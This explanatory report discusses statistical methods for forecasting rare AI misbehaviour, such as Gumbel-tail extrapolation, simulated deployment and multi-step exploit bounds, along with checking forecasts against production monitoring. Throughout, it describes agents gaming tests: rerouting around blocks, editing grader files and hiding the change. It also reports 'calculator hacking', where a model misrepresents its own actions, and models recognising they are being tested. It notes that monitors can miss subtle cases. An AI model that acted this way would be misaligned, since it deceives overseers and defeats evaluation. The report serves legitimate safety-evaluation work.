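The elicitation probability is the probability that a fixed prompt or task produces the behaviour on any one sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses elicitation probabilities from a small evaluation set to forecast the riskiest of a much larger number of deployed queries. These probabilities can be informative even if no failure has occurred. A query that fails once in 1,000 samples is riskier than one that fails once in a million, although both will probably produce no failure when sampled once.

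The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the evaluation set.

2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ but has no upper limit, so extending a trend in it can never predict a probability above 1.

3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share $S$ of all queries that are at least as risky as each of them. In a set of 1,000, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Then fit a straight line, $\log S=a\psi+b$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, shows that the upper tails of many distributions come close to this form, called a Gumbel tail.

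4. Extend the line to the deployment size. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is $-(\log n+b)/a$, which converts back to a probability.

If the line holds, $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% ($10^{-4}$), and one in 1,000 has at least 1% ($10^{-2}$). The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the method predicts 10% ($10^{-1}$) for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, 32% for the riskiest of 100,000, and 56% for the riskiest of a million.

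Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Using two Claude models and their base versions, they made forecasts for as many as 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, a calculation that takes a single pass through the model.

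They also tested misaligned actions by giving a Claude model different system prompts and multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned (power-seeking, for example). The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, so ordinary queries largely determined its forecast of the extremes. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

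| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Riskiest system prompt, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that produce a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The forecasts for the riskiest harmful query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method gives no uncertainty estimate that would help an evaluator spot such misses.

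In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 to 500 complete answers per query, which is closer to what an agent evaluation would have to do. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They excluded substances for which any of 100 initial queries had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more, so the test covered cases where a developer would need a forecast.

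### Later tests of tail forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the evaluation set.

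Their analysis divides the error into three parts. The first is random noise, which takes the same form for every model and usually pushes the forecast up a little. The second comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too low when the tail rises faster than the fitted line. The third arises when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of task that the evaluation set happens to lack. This may partly explain why real prompts were harder to forecast than the queries in the original tests, which a model had generated from similar instructions.

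Test sets that lack some kinds of task are a particular problem for measuring rerouting. Suppose one blocked task in 5,000 has a grader file that the agent can edit. A test set of 300 blocked tasks has a 94% chance of including no task with an editable grader file, while 20,000 blocked tasks in deployment will include about four. A line fitted to the other tasks cannot predict what an agent will do with that file.

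Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its forecasts become more accurate. Their two main experiments used a language model guarding a password and a small neural network moving through a grid with traps. The training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14. The grid experiment is, to their knowledge, the first use of the method outside language models.

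Angell and colleagues also applied extreme-value theory, after estimating each query's risk with importance sampling. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, a set only 2.3 times as large.

None of these tests used a language-model agent that works through a task with tools and can cheat on it. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 rollouts, which would cost $500,000 to $5 million at the Reward Hacking Benchmark's prices. Jones and colleagues suggest saving samples by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. But even 100 rollouts per task give noisy estimates. If the true rate were 1% on every task, the highest measured rate among 1,000 tasks would usually be 5 or 6%, and the Gumbel fit would extrapolate from sampling noise.

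### Differences that no interval covers

Confidence intervals don't account for differences between the test and real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates measured after release. To make the forecasts, they took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a newer model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production data. Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of those rates.

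The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

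A fivefold error either way turns a projection of 200 events into a range of 40 to 1,000, even without sampling error. Increasing the test from 300 to 3,000 blocked rollouts would narrow the sampling range to about 135 to 285 if the measured rate stayed at 1%, but it would not reduce the fivefold error. Beyond a certain sample size, the evaluator gains more by making the test environment realistic than by adding rollouts.

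**Different tasks.** The projection can be far off if the mix of tasks in deployment differs from the mix in the test. Suppose half of the blocked test tasks are hard, with a rerouting rate of 2%, and the rest are easy, with a rate of zero. If only a tenth of blocked tasks in deployment are hard, the expected number of events falls from 200 to 40. Evaluators can correct for this by weighting the rate for each kind of task by its share in deployment, but only for the kinds they have tested.

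Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, including those from coding and reward-hacking benchmarks, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but doesn't show that it behaves differently. In alignment evaluations, models also mentioned being tested without being asked in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production.

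The rate measured in a test could be too low or too high. It would be too low if the agent behaves better when there are signs that someone is checking, and too high if the agent treats the test as a game and looks for tricks, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Mouzouni's study when the prompt described a puzzle.

Building tests from real work reduces this problem, but this is harder for agents because their tools depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 transcripts from OpenAI employees' coding agents and had a language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had access to the original transcript, the code and past tool responses, another model picked the simulated transcript as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this access, it did so 11.6% of the time. To forecast rerouting, the simulation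 would also have to reproduce the block and every other route, including routes that nobody has noticed.

A forecast for one model may not hold for the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also changed while the same model was in use. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change between adjacent releases, though system prompt updates may explain part of it.

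If deployed agents can communicate, as the agents did in METR's investigation, one agent's discovery can spread to the others. There may then be a small chance of thousands of events, which the average doesn't show. The formula for the probability of at least one event also no longer applies, because it assumes independence.

**Retries.** A rate per attempt understates the risk if users or agents can try again. With five independent attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 4.9% chance of at least one success. Agents that learn from failure can succeed more often. When Anand and colleagues allowed eight wrong guesses per workflow, a program that guessed at random finished 1.27% of workflows, while one that remembered its failed guesses finished 6.54%. With 56 wrong guesses allowed, the two programs finished 79% and 100%.

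### Exploits that take several steps

An exploit may require an agent to find the grader, get write access, change the result and hide the change. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so evaluators can test each step separately from a prepared state, much as in multilevel splitting. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what zero successes in such tests imply about a long series of attempts.

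One paper reanalyses a published evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of four steps. For either model, it calculates how many attempts (single tries at one step) an agent could make while the chance of completing all four steps stays at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures support a limit of only 10.

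Ten failures at a single step are consistent with a success probability of up to 31%, but 40 failures in a row would be extremely improbable if all four steps had that probability. If the steps have equal probabilities, the full record is consistent with at most about 8.8% per step. An agent that loses its progress after each failure needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 16,600. In $B$ attempts, such a run can start in at most $B-3$ places, so the total risk is at most $(B-3)\times0.088^4$, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and the probability of that already exceeds 1% with 11 attempts.

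These results depend on the strong assumption that the success probability in deployment never exceeds the one measured from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this. A shared cause of success across steps would also make the calculation wrong. Suppose 1% of deployments have a misconfiguration that makes every step succeed, and no step succeeds in the others. Each step then has a 1% success rate, but the chance of completing two steps is also 1%, not the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two rates.

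The model also assumes that the agent can't skip a step or reach the goal another way. An agent that reroutes violates this assumption, so a clean record for one four-step exploit doesn't set an upper limit on the risk from a different exploit. An evaluator could set a limit for each known route and add them up, but the total wouldn't cover unknown routes.

### Checking the forecast after release

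A developer can test a projection by fixing the predicted rate, the definition of an exploit and the judge's instructions before release, then applying the same measurement to production data. Williams and colleagues recommend checking whether a new kind of misbehaviour has appeared, whether known kinds became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

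In the example of a million tasks, the first 100,000 should include about 2,000 blocked tasks and 20 reroutings, with a range of about 4 to 58. The range should be somewhat wider, because the number of reroutings in deployment also varies by chance. If the monitor finds 90, the test underestimated the rate or the monitor is raising too many false alarms. If it finds none, the rate may be lower than expected or the monitor may be missing cases. Testing the monitor on transcripts of known exploits helps distinguish these two explanations. A monitor that catches half the cases should find about 10, so the developer has to adjust for its sensitivity before comparing its count with the prediction.

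Production data soon become more informative than the original experiment. If the monitor correctly finds 20 reroutings in the first 2,000 blocked tasks, the projected range for reroutings in the remaining 900,000 tasks narrows from about 40–520 to about 110–280.

A zero count from a large deployment also needs careful interpretation. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's March 2026 report covers five months of monitoring across tens of millions of agent transcripts. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, while about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests. With no events in 10 million independent transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10 million on the rate of events that the monitor would flag. If the monitor catches only one serious case in ten, the limit for all serious cases is 3 in a million. OpenAI says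 that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees are most likely to notice obvious cases, so this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones.

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as an early warning. For agents, a developer could randomly sample production tasks in which the agent met the block, rerun each one several times in a sandbox, and update the tail forecast with the results. The forecast would then include new kinds of task as users submit them.

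Production monitoring normally has no comparison group in which the route stays open. The developer can therefore use it to check the predicted rate of alternative exploits, but not to determine how many of them the block caused. Comparing the weeks before and after a block can't isolate its effect, because rates also drift for other reasons. To measure rerouting, the developer can run the sampled tasks in the sandbox both with the route open and with it blocked.
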